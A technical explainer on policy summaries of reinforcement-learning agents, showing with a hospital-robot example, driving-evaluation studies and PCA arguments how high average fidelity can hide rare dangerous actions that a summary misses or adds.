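# Average fidelity scores and the rare dangerous actions a policy summary misses

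## Policy summaries and how their fidelity is scored

A policy summary is a small model that approximates the decision rule of a trained AI agent. The agent's own rule is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters, too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore fit a smaller model to it, such as a decision tree or a handful of numbers, and use that to predict what the agent will do. They usually grade the summary by its average fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the agent. A summary can score close to 100% and still be wrong about the few actions that could injure someone. Researchers use separate methods to find, weight and count those actions.

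### States, actions and the states an agent visits

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which is the information available to it, takes an action, and then receives a reward and a new state. The policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action. The agent is trained to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

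A hazard state is a state in which at least one available action can lead to serious harm. A robot that carries parcels along hospital corridors is in a hazard state when a person is one metre ahead of it, or when it is at the top of an open staircase. Its state consists of its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. It earns reward for each delivery and loses a little for every second that passes. In an empty corridor, "forward" has a higher Q-value than "stop" because stopping only wastes time. With a person one metre ahead, "stop" should have the higher Q-value, but whether the robot stops depends on what it learned in training.

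The robot meets some states far more often than others. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, define the visited-state distribution of a policy over an episode that runs from step 0 to step T as

d(s) = [Pr(s₀ = s) + Pr(s₁ = s) + … + Pr(s_T = s)] / (T + 1)

The weight of state s is the probability of finding the agent in s, averaged over the time steps of the episode. If the robot spends 60 of every 100 steps in the empty main corridor, the corridor states have a total weight of 0.6. The weights depend on both the building and the policy. For example, a robot that always takes the lift is hardly ever on the stairs, so the stair states have very little weight.

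### Trees, smaller networks and latent variables

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque policy. The most common kind is the decision tree, which accounts for 17 of the 34 surrogate-model works in Saulières's review. (Saulières reserves "policy summary" for selections of telling episodes or states, but a surrogate is also a summary because it is a smaller description that yields the actions.) A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, and each path ends in a leaf that names an action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows a tree for LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a craft between two flags. For a craft with vertical velocity −0.58 and angular velocity −0.05, the path runs through three tests: vertical velocity at most −0.05, angular velocity at most 0.02, and vertical velocity at most −0.1. All three hold, so the path ends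 at the leaf "fire main engine".

Trees also exist for agents whose actions are quantities, such as an amount of acceleration. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees in which each test can combine several features of the state and each leaf contains a linear formula. It then merges neighbouring leaves into rules. For Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock itself out of a valley, two such rules performed as well as the original network.

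A summary can also be another neural network. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to make one. Compression keeps the structure of the original network and stores its weights in less memory, for instance by using fewer digits. Distillation trains a new model, which may be a smaller network or a tree, on the original's outputs. A compressed network is hardly easier to read than the original, but it can run on weak hardware, such as the delivery robot's onboard computer.

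The most drastic reduction describes a policy by a few latent variables, numbers that someone infers from an agent's behaviour or weights and that a fixed formula turns back into predictions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, and the summary has ten latent variables, collected in a vector w. To decode it, one lists the features of an object (red, cross-shaped) in a vector φ and computes the object's value,

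v = φ · Sw

where S is a matrix that all agents share. S sets how strongly training acts on each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. With a single object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The "action" here is coarse: the ten numbers predict where an agent ends up and leave out the individual steps. Tenedini and colleagues decode latent variables into the complete weights of a policy, at a compression of up to 121,801 to 1.

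### Why summarise a series of checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints. They may want to know when a habit appeared, such as when the delivery robot began to pass people at speed. Comparing the weights of two checkpoints is a poor way to find out because, as Tenedini and colleagues point out, many different weight settings produce nearly the same behaviour. If ten numbers describe each checkpoint's behaviour, a developer can plot them over training and look for the point where one of them changes.

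The maze experiments suggest that the whole course of training matters, not only its end. Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each, then continued training copies of each agent on eight further goals. After the second stage, agents still valued features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

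Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, computes the latent variables from a description of the training alone. In the simplest case, each stage moves w in a single direction, set by the goal's features and S, until the value of that goal reaches a fixed level. They fitted the shared settings only to agents trained in one stage and could then predict the preferences of agents trained in two. Such a summary might therefore warn a developer about a training plan before anyone carries it out. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent. A variant that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, which suggests that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

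### The average-fidelity formula and its variants

Write π for the policy and π̂ for its summary, and let s₁ to s_N be the test states. Average fidelity is

F = (1/N) · Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all N test states and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. If the hospital records 1,000 states from the robot's rounds and a tree names the robot's action in 970 of them, F is 97%. When the test states come from the agent's own episodes, each kind of state counts in proportion to d(s), so the main corridor decides most of the score.

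Dahlin and colleagues trace fidelity to 1995 work on extracting rules from neural networks. That work defined fidelity as the probability that the rules and the network classify an input the same way, and distinguished it from accuracy, the probability that the rules classify an input correctly. A policy summary that reproduces all of an agent's actions, including its mistakes, therefore has perfect fidelity.

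The formula does not specify which states to test. For Mountain Car, whose state consists of a position and a velocity, Dahlin and colleagues divided each range into 100 steps and compared the two policies at all 10,000 grid points. This gives a state that the car never reaches the same weight as one it passes through in every episode. Most agents have too many state variables for a grid, so for those Dahlin and colleagues use a validation set. Grid agreement and agreement on visited states are therefore different quantities, although papers report both as a percentage of matching actions.

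Comparing only the most likely actions is too coarse for stochastic policies. Suppose in some state the robot goes forward with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, while the summary gives 0.6 and 0.4. "Forward" is the most likely action in both, so this comparison shows full agreement. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is 0.3. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the robot's probability to the summary's, weighted by the robot's probabilities, and is about 0.23. It grows without limit as the summary's probability for something the robot actually does approaches zero. Brown and Young fit their model using KL divergence and check it using total variation distance, both computed over the possible outcomes of an episode.

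When actions are quantities, the two actions almost never match exactly, so researchers use the mean squared error between them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure it on test data, while Tenedini and colleagues train their decoder to reduce it on a fresh sample of states at every step. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but the result is still an average over the states the researchers sampled.

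### Fidelity figures from recent papers

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, summarised agents that play two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner. They grouped the visited states by how much each feature contributed to the agent's decision and looked for states on the boundary between two groups. They then fitted the summaries to the actions the agent chose in those boundary states. One boundary state per pair of actions gives 36 states for MsPacman, which has nine actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has eighteen. They report fidelity as an average over 100 episodes. In ReShap, Qian and colleagues dropped the selection of boundary states and fitted each summary to every state from 1,000 episodes of the agent's play.

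Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, worked with teams of simulated drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and capture targets. They tested their decision trees on 20,000 state–action pairs not used to fit them. In the table, PPO and DQN are standard training algorithms, and logistic regression is a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability for each action.

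| Source | Environment and agent | Summary | Average fidelity | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | MsPacman, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | 36 boundary states |
| Qian and Zhao | RoadRunner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | 153 boundary states |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | All states from 1,000 episodes |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | All states from 1,000 episodes |
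| Farooq and Iqbal | Five drones | Decision tree | 97.9% | 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes |

These percentages do not rank the methods, because they depend heavily on the task and on the summary's input. Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached only 78.2% when they worked from the drones' raw observations. The rest of their fidelity came from hand-designed features, such as distances to neighbours and the content of messages. High fidelity is also easy to reach when the agent is very simple. In both Atari games of the ReShap experiments, the agent trained with a third algorithm, A2C, took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with a single leaf matches such an agent perfectly, and Qian and colleagues rightly treat the result as uninformative.

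High fidelity is also hard to combine with small size. The drone trees that scored 97.9% have about 1,800 internal nodes each, which suits a verification program better than a human reader. For people, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

### Predicting the agent and replacing it

A hospital might leave its robot's network in control and use the tree summary to predict what the network will do, or it might replace the network with the tree because the tree needs less computation or is easier to check.

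A summary used to predict the agent needs to be accurate in the states the agent visits, so the agent's own episodes are the right test data as long as the building and its people stay the same. If the summary replaces the agent, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the tree steers slightly further left than the network did. After a few metres the robot is close to a wall, in a position the network never reached and for which the tree has no examples, so its next action may be worse. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call this model drift and use it to explain why a lower error on test data did not always improve performance across their nine control tasks.

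To fix this, they first cluster the visited states so that crowded regions count for less, and add a little noise to reach neighbouring states. After fitting the rules, they run them as the policy and compare their actions with those the original network would have chosen in the same states. They add the states where the actions differ greatly to the data and fit the rules again. VIPER, an earlier method for extracting decision trees, repeats a similar loop and uses Q-values to weight the states.

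The LunarLander results show that a summary can suit one purpose much better than the other. The tree agreed with the DQN agent more often than logistic regression did, 78.0% against 73.0%. But when each controlled the lander in the agent's place, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore use return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a replacement for the agent, but it would be a mistake for predicting the agent's actions, since a summary that earns about twice the agent's return must be acting differently from the agent.

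The same gap appears in continuous control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree meant to replace a network that balances a pole on a cart. Given the same recorded states, the tree outputs forces close to the network's. When the tree controls the cart, however, it switches rapidly between distinct force levels, where the network makes fine adjustments.

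One way to test a replacement policy is to run both it and the original and compare the results. Dahlin and colleagues started the network and each tree from the same 400 points of Mountain Car and measured how far their returns differed. As they let ordinary decision trees grow deeper, agreement on the grid rose steadily, but the difference in returns increased slightly.

Episode length also matters. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the probability of a bad event under the network is at most the probability under the tree plus H · ε, where H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement between the two. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the added term is 4.2. Because no probability exceeds 1, the bound gives no information here. Farooq and Iqbal note this and use simulation instead.

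### Missed and added dangerous actions

Most disagreements between the robot and the tree lower fidelity but do no harm. For example, the robot may pass a pillar on the left where the tree would have passed it on the right. In a hazard state, however, it matters whether the robot or the tree chose the dangerous action.

A summary misses a dangerous action when the policy acts dangerously but the summary predicts a safe action. For example, the network drives the robot towards a person sitting on the floor, but the tree predicts "stop". This matters most when the tree is used to predict what the network will do, because an engineer who relies on the tree will approve a robot that hits people in that situation. If the tree replaces the network, the disagreement is harmless at that moment, since the tree would stop the robot.

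An added dangerous action is the reverse, where the policy acts safely but the summary chooses or predicts a dangerous action. For example, the network stops at the top of the stairs and the tree goes forward. An engineer who only consults the tree gets a false alarm, which wastes time and loses the tree some of their trust. If a hospital has put the tree in control of the robot, the robot falls down the stairs.

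Either error lowers average fidelity by the same amount as the harmless detour around the pillar. The score also counts a state as a success when the policy and the summary choose the same dangerous action. This is correct when the engineer uses the summary to predict the policy, because the summary shows the danger. But if the summary replaces the policy, it will take the same dangerous actions even if its fidelity is perfect.

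Farooq and Iqbal come close to separating these cases. They use the tree for prediction and check it with a verification program, while the networks keep flying the drones. Of the disagreements between tree and network, 68% fell in crowded regions and only 7%, or about 0.15% of all tested states, fell in states where another drone was within two cells. If drones rarely come that close, the tree could still be wrong in a large share of those states. They also found a collision rate of 0.3% in the verified model of the tree, compared with 0.2% in 10,000 simulated episodes of the networks. The totals are close, and the tree's error is on the cautious side. But totals can match even when the individual collisions differ, because a collision that the tree misses and one that it adds cancel out.

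## Why a high average can hide a dangerous action

Suppose the hospital records 1,000,000 states from the robot's rounds, and only 100 of them are hazard states. The network stops the robot in 50 of these. In the other 50, a person is sitting on the floor, and the network keeps the robot moving because it never learned to stop for anyone so low. Two engineers each fit a tree to the network, producing summary A and summary B.

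### Two summaries of one robot

Summary A matches the network everywhere except in the 50 states with a person on the floor, where it predicts "stop". Its average fidelity is 999,950 / 1,000,000, or 99.995%. Summary B predicts all 50 dangerous actions correctly but is wrong in 30,000 harmless states, mostly about which side of a pillar the robot will pass on. Its average fidelity is 97%.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
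|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 50 | 30,000 |
| Average fidelity | 99.995% | 97% |
| Fidelity in the 100 hazard states | 50% | 100% |
| Dangerous actions predicted | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Anyone who chooses by average fidelity will choose A. If they then use A to check whether the robot ever drives at a person, they will find no such case and approve the robot. With B they would find all 50 cases, though with some confusion about pillars.

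Reporting the average to more decimal places does not solve the problem. The hazard states make up 0.01% of the visited states, so a summary that is wrong in every one of them can still score 99.99%. A smaller test set usually hides the problem completely. If the hospital tests A on 1,000 states drawn at random from the million, A will score exactly 100% about 95% of the time.

### The performance-difference identity

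Average fidelity counts disagreements without asking what they cost. For a summary that takes control of the robot, there is an exact formula for the cost:

J(π) − J(π̂) = H · Σ d̂(s) · [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s))]

Here J is the expected return of an episode, H is the number of steps in it, and the sum runs over all states. The Q-values are those of the agent π, while d̂ is the visited-state distribution of the summary π̂. (The state has to include the time left in the episode, because the same action can be worth less near the end.)

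H · d̂(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in one episode when the robot follows the summary. The difference in square brackets is the loss of value, which is how much return the robot loses if it takes the summary's action once in s and then follows the agent again. The loss of value is zero where the summary and the agent choose the same action.

To see why the formula holds, suppose the tree controls the robot for the first few steps and the network controls it for the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the network's actions with one of the tree's, in whatever state the tree has reached. The expected return falls by the loss of value in that state. As the handover moves from the start of the episode to the end, these changes add up to the whole difference between the network's return and the tree's. The teaching note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives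 a version for endless episodes, in which later rewards count for less, and cites *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

A rare error can lower a policy's return more than a frequent one, as some made-up numbers for the hospital robot show. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the tree passes pillars on the wrong side 30 times, and each detour lowers the return by 0.01, for a loss of 0.3 per episode. The tree also drives forward at the top of the stairs, where the network would stop. It gets there only once in 10,000 episodes, but the fall lowers the return by 5,000, for an average loss of 0.5 per episode. The stairs therefore lower the average return more than the pillars do, although the pillar errors occur in 3% of all steps and the stair error in one step in ten million.

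### How errors compound over an episode

The identity uses the states that the summary visits, but engineers usually measure fidelity on the states that the agent visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound for this case, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. They count costs instead of rewards, with a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. If C is the expected total cost of an episode and ε is the summary's error rate on the agent's states, then

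C(π̂) ≤ C(π) + H² · ε

C(π) is the cost the agent itself would incur. The other term contains two factors of H. The summary has H chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most H · ε. After that mistake, it may be in a part of the building the agent never visited, where nothing is known about the summary's actions, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at each of up to H steps. Multiplying H · ε by H gives H² · ε.

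This worst case can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time must use its own previous output. They give a formula for the expected number of mistakes, which yields about 37 for an error rate of 0.1% and a sequence of 300 items. If the errors did not affect one another, the expected number would be 0.3. The formula matches a process in which one error makes every later output wrong until another error makes them right again.

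Like Farooq and Iqbal's bound, this one becomes useless for long episodes. With 1,000 steps and a fidelity of 99.9%, H² · ε is 1,000, which is the highest cost an episode of that length can have. At 97% fidelity, H² · ε exceeds the highest possible cost for any episode of 34 steps or more.

The bound improves if the engineer measures the error rate on the summary's own states. The added loss is then at most u · H · ε, where u is the largest loss of value that any single wrong action can cause. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small when the agent can recover from a mistake within a few steps. A robot that drifts towards a wall can steer back, so u is small in a corridor. It cannot recover from a fall down the stairs, so near stairs u can be as large as the loss over all the remaining steps, and the guarantee is weakest where mistakes are most dangerous.

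An engineer runs into this problem when using the tree to simulate a whole round of deliveries, because the tree then chooses every step. Using the tree only to predict the network's next action avoids it.

### One wrong action against ninety-nine

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, constructed a task in which the worse of two policies has the lower error rate. The task, from their Theorem 2.3, is a chain of states with k positions on either side of the start. With k = 99, the positions run from −99 to 99, the agent starts at 0, and an episode lasts at most 300 steps. The agent moves left or right. At position −98 it can also go "down", which leads to a reward of 300. Position 99 gives a reward slightly below 300, say 299.5. All other positions give nothing, and moving past either end of the chain ends the episode.

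The best policy moves left 98 times and then goes down, for a return of 300. Consider two simpler policies that might stand in for it:

| Policy | Decisions that differ from the best policy | Agreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 100 | 99% | 0 |
| Always right | 99 of 100 | 1% | 299.5 |

"Always left" matches the best policy for 98 moves, but it fails to turn at −98 and gets nothing. "Always right" chooses wrongly at every position where it has a choice, but loses only half a point.

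The performance-difference identity explains both results. At −98, moving left instead of down loses the whole 300, and the policy visits that position once, so the gap is 300. On the right-hand side, the first 98 wrong moves lose nothing. According to the proof in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the episode is long enough for the best policy to turn round and still reach the large reward. Only the last step, from 98 to 99, removes that chance, and it loses 0.5.

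As the chain gets longer, the agreement of "always left" approaches 100% while its return stays at zero. High agreement alone therefore cannot guarantee any return. The theorem does not establish how often real tasks look like this, and a tree with one extra test could add the missing turn. But Bastani and colleagues note that less artificial tasks have critical states too. In cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a policy that lets the pole drop loses all later reward. Their method, VIPER, therefore gives critical states more weight when it fits a tree.

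### Why a summary can score better than the agent

Running the summary and checking its return can reveal a dangerous action that the summary has added, but only if the test episodes reach the state where it happens. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the tree played perfectly in their test episodes. A verification program then found a failure that those episodes had not shown. From a starting position near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position.

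Checking the return can mislead when the tree misses a dangerous action. The performance-difference identity holds for any agent, including one that makes mistakes. If the network drives at a person where the tree would stop, the tree's action has the higher Q-value, so the loss of value is negative. Such disagreements raise the tree's return above the network's.

Suppose that each collision lowers the return by 1,000 and each of summary B's harmless errors lowers it by 0.01. For simplicity, assume that summaries A and B both meet the same million states as the network. When A controls the robot, it stops for the 50 people on the floor, and its return is 50,000 higher than the network's. B hits all 50, as the network does, and its return is 300 lower than the network's. A now scores higher than B on return as well as on average fidelity. But A's return is higher because it leaves out the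 network's rare error, and that omission also makes it a worse description of the hospital's robot, one that would lead an engineer to approve a dangerous machine.

The engineer could instead treat any difference in return as a warning, whether the summary does worse or better. A difference of 50,000 would then count heavily against A. I expect few people would read a higher return that way, since it normally counts as a success. The check also works only if the reward penalizes the harm. If nobody added a collision penalty to the hospital robot's reward, the robot loses only the seconds it takes to get past a person it hits, and the returns of A and the network will be almost equal.

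Kakade and Langford observe a similar problem with expected return, which hardly responds to better actions in states the agent seldom reaches, even if those states matter for the best possible result. In their two-state example, the agent initially spends 20% of its time in one state, but as it learns to do well in the other, this falls to as little as one step in ten million. They propose starting episodes from a more even spread of states so that rare ones count for more.

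### The same gap in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem and have studied it for longer. Testing a driving network on the road is expensive and dangerous, so they often test it offline by showing it recordings of an expert's drive and measuring how far its steering differs from the expert's. The network then has the same relation to the expert as a replacement summary has to its agent.

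Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, checked how well this test predicts actual driving. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, saved checkpoints of each, and tested them in a town and weather they had not seen in training. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. For the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

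Two driving networks had similar average prediction errors, and both often strayed from the expert's steering. One completed most of its trips, but the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. In the recorded data, the visible difference between them was one large, brief steering error in a turn, which the average concealed.

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar pattern in real dashboard videos, on which three existing networks had to choose between accelerating, braking, left and right. They could not let these networks drive, so this part of the study concerns predictions only:

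| Network | All data | Straight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 78.0% | 90.0% | 32.4% |
| CNN + LSTM | 81.8% | 90.2% | 49.3% |
| FCN + LSTM | 83.3% | 90.4% | 50.7% |

The feedforward network considers one image at a time, while the other two also remember earlier images. The weakest and strongest networks differ by about 5 percentage points in overall accuracy and by about 18 in turns. Even the strongest is wrong in nearly half of the turns, although its overall accuracy is 83.3%.

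Better test data raised the correlation more than better formulas did. When Codevilla and colleagues added views from two side cameras, which show the road as if the car had strayed from the expert's path, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Changing the formula while keeping the original recordings brought it to 0.65 at best. The side-camera result fits the argument about compounding errors, since a network in control has to handle positions the expert never reached. They also gave more weight to errors at high speed, reasonably assuming that these do more damage, but this did not help.

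Later work on harder routes found that the problem was worse. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 model variants on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. They used the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The two formulas that had done best in 2018 correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56. They suggest this is partly because recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it can hide what happens in critical moments.

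Aich and colleagues therefore weight each error by the model's uncertainty. They estimate the uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input, with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the outputs vary. The weighting raised the correlation to 0.69, and to 0.80 when they compared separately trained networks instead. On an outdoor route with a radio-controlled car, however, the plain error tracked the driving score better than the weighted one. The method has a weakness for policy summaries, because a tree like A may predict "stop" for the person on the floor without any uncertainty.

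In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for recent driving systems. Across seven of them, the distance between predicted and recorded paths had no significant correlation with the driving score. A newer offline score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems. It simulates the next four seconds and multiplies the result by separate marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so a crash can reduce the score for that scene to zero.

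An offline test can predict the driving score well and still be a poor guide to which car will hit someone. The collision mark alone had a correlation of 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for the mark for progress along the route. With only eight systems, these correlations are not conclusive, and all eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little to tell them apart. The driving score also combines collisions with other faults. Under one of its two scoring protocols, a car that hits a pedestrian keeps 50% of its score for the route, and a car that twice drives too slowly keeps 49%.

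### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Some averages discard the worst results on purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing training algorithms by the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest 25% and the highest 25% of the runs and averages the rest. This is reasonable because researchers often train an algorithm only three to ten times per task, and a single outlier can dominate an ordinary mean. But if eight training runs produce six summaries with a fidelity of 98% and two with 60%, the ordinary mean is 88.5% and the interquartile mean is 98%.

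Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, report an interquartile mean of "fidelity" for their method REACT, which explains an agent by showing a small set of its episodes. The word has a different meaning there. Their score is

S = Σ (|τ| / L) · |R̄ − r_τ|

where τ is an episode in the set, |τ| is its length, L is the total length of all the episodes, r_τ is the return of τ, and R̄ is the mean size of the returns. S measures how widely the returns of the chosen episodes vary, and no summary's actions enter into it. On their simplest grid, episodes from the agent's usual starting point score 0.

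Each experiment used ten random seeds, so the interquartile mean is most naturally read as the average of the ten scores after dropping the two or three lowest and the two or three highest. It therefore discards low-scoring runs rather than low-scoring states. With this score, dropping the highest values may matter more. In one of the grids, the agent can fall into a hole, which deducts 50 points and ends the episode. A set of episodes that includes such a fall will tend to have widely varying returns and a high S, so the trimming could remove the runs in which the danger appeared.

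Trimming over states would be even worse. Wrong predictions score lowest, so dropping the lowest-scoring 25% of a million states removes all 50 of A's errors and all 30,000 of B's. Both summaries then score 100%, as does any other summary with an average fidelity of at least 75%.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, so that bad runs are visible. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN occasionally produced an agent that failed catastrophically in nearly every environment tested. Some LunarLander agents flew away until the episode ran out, and in a task set beside a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off immediately every time.

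## Why a few latent variables lose rare behaviour first

Most fitting methods minimise average error, so averaging affects what a summary contains before anyone grades it. An engineer who finds a gap in a decision tree can add another test, but a summary made of ten latent variables has room for only ten numbers. The fitting procedure uses them for whatever reduces the average error most. Capturing a dangerous action that occurs in one state out of thousands reduces that error very little, so the action is among the first things the summary leaves out.

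### From checkpoints to latent variables

Suppose the developers of the hospital robot saved 200 checkpoints during training and want to describe each one with a few numbers. They choose a set of probe states, say 10,000 drawn at random from the robot's rounds, feed every probe state to every checkpoint, and record the action. For simplicity, assume there are only two actions, recorded as 1 for "forward" and 0 for "stop". Each checkpoint then gives a row of 10,000 ones and zeros.

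An encoder turns each row into k latent variables, and a decoder turns those back into 10,000 predicted actions. The developers choose the encoder and decoder that minimise the average reconstruction error,

E = (1 / CN) · Σ (x_ci − x̂_ci)²

where x_ci is the recorded action of checkpoint c in probe state i, x̂_ci is the decoded action, and the sum runs over all C = 200 checkpoints and N = 10,000 states. If the decoder rounds its outputs to 0 or 1, E is the share of wrong predictions, or 1 minus the average fidelity.

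The choice of probe states limits what the summary can contain. A random sample of 10,000 of the robot's million recorded states has about a 60% chance of missing all 50 states with a person on the floor. If it misses them, the fit has no data on what any checkpoint does in those states.

There is some reason to expect that a few numbers can describe most of a policy's behaviour. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked the predictions of networks with many different architectures and training methods, and found that during training they all stayed on effectively the same low-dimensional surface, even though writing out one network's predictions takes millions of numbers. However, those networks were classifiers rather than policies, and a surface can fit predictions well overall and still be wrong about a few of them.

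### What principal component analysis keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to do the compression. It subtracts each probe state's mean action across the 200 checkpoints, then finds the direction along which the checkpoints vary most, where a direction is a list of 10,000 weights whose squares add up to 1. Each later direction has the most variance of all those at right angles to the earlier ones. A checkpoint's latent variables are its positions along the first k directions. No other linear method with k variables has a smaller average squared error, and the remaining error comes entirely from the variance along the directions left out.

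Suppose the robot's checkpoints differ in two habits. Half of them wait at empty corridor crossings and half drive on, and 2,000 of the probe states show such a crossing. In each of these states, half the checkpoints are 0.5 above the mean and half are 0.5 below it, so the variance is 0.25. Each checkpoint does the same thing in all 2,000 states, so a single direction captures all of this variation, with a variance of 2,000 × 0.25 = 500.

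The other habit is to keep driving when a person is sitting on the floor. It is independent of the first and appears in only one probe state. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of checkpoints that keep driving, so it cannot exceed 0.25.

| Habit | Probe states | Checkpoints with the habit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at empty crossings | 2,000 | 100 of 200 | 500 |
| Drives at a person on the floor | 1 | 100 of 200 | 0.25 |
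| Drives at a person on the floor | 1 | 10 of 200 | 0.0475 |

With one latent variable, PCA keeps the variation in behaviour at crossings. For the person on the floor, the decoder can only return the mean over checkpoints, so it predicts the same action for all of them. If 10 of the 200 checkpoints drive on, it still predicts "stop" for those ten, which are the ones the developers need to find. This error lowers the fidelity for each of the ten by only 0.01%, to 9,999 / 10,000. A plot of the latent variable over training would show when the robot began to wait at crossings, but not when it began to drive at people.

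A common rule for choosing the number of dimensions is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, applied this rule to a single trained agent for Mountain Car. They reduced the 64 outputs of the second-to-last layer of its network to 13 dimensions, because 13 components explained over 99.9% of the variance. In the robot example, the crossings alone explain 500 / 500.25, or 99.95%, of the variance, so a 99.9% threshold would keep only one component.

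Remman and Lekkas then grouped similar stretches of the agent's episodes into clusters. Their algorithm labels a stretch as noise if it has too few close neighbours. They assigned each of these stretches to the nearest cluster, which could group a rare manoeuvre with common ones. The clusters still helped them find places where the agent drove badly.

PCA risks losing a rare habit only when that habit is unrelated to anything common. If the checkpoints that drive on at crossings were also the ones that drive at people, the first component would predict both. *Contrastive Proxy Forests* (2026), which deals with hidden factors in multimodal records rather than with agents, proves a general result about such losses. If variation unrelated to a factor is stronger than the trace the factor leaves in the data, and has enough dimensions to fill the whole summary, the principal components contain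 no information about the factor. The same proposition covers linear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer.

A nonlinear encoder can store more in each variable, so a single number with four distinct values could record both of the robot's habits. But when half the checkpoints have each habit, correctly predicting what the robot does at crossings lowers E 2,000 times as much as correctly predicting what it does when a person is on the floor, so training only weakly favours such a code.

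### Compressing the weights of whole policies

Some researchers compress a policy's weights instead of a record of its actions. In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) trained 74,000 small networks to balance a pole on a cart, then reduced the 212 weights of each to 32 latent variables, minimising the error in the weights. The best group of networks kept the pole up for 185 steps on average, but new networks drawn from a latent space fitted to that group kept it up for only 116. Chang and colleagues attributed part of the gap to their type of autoencoder.

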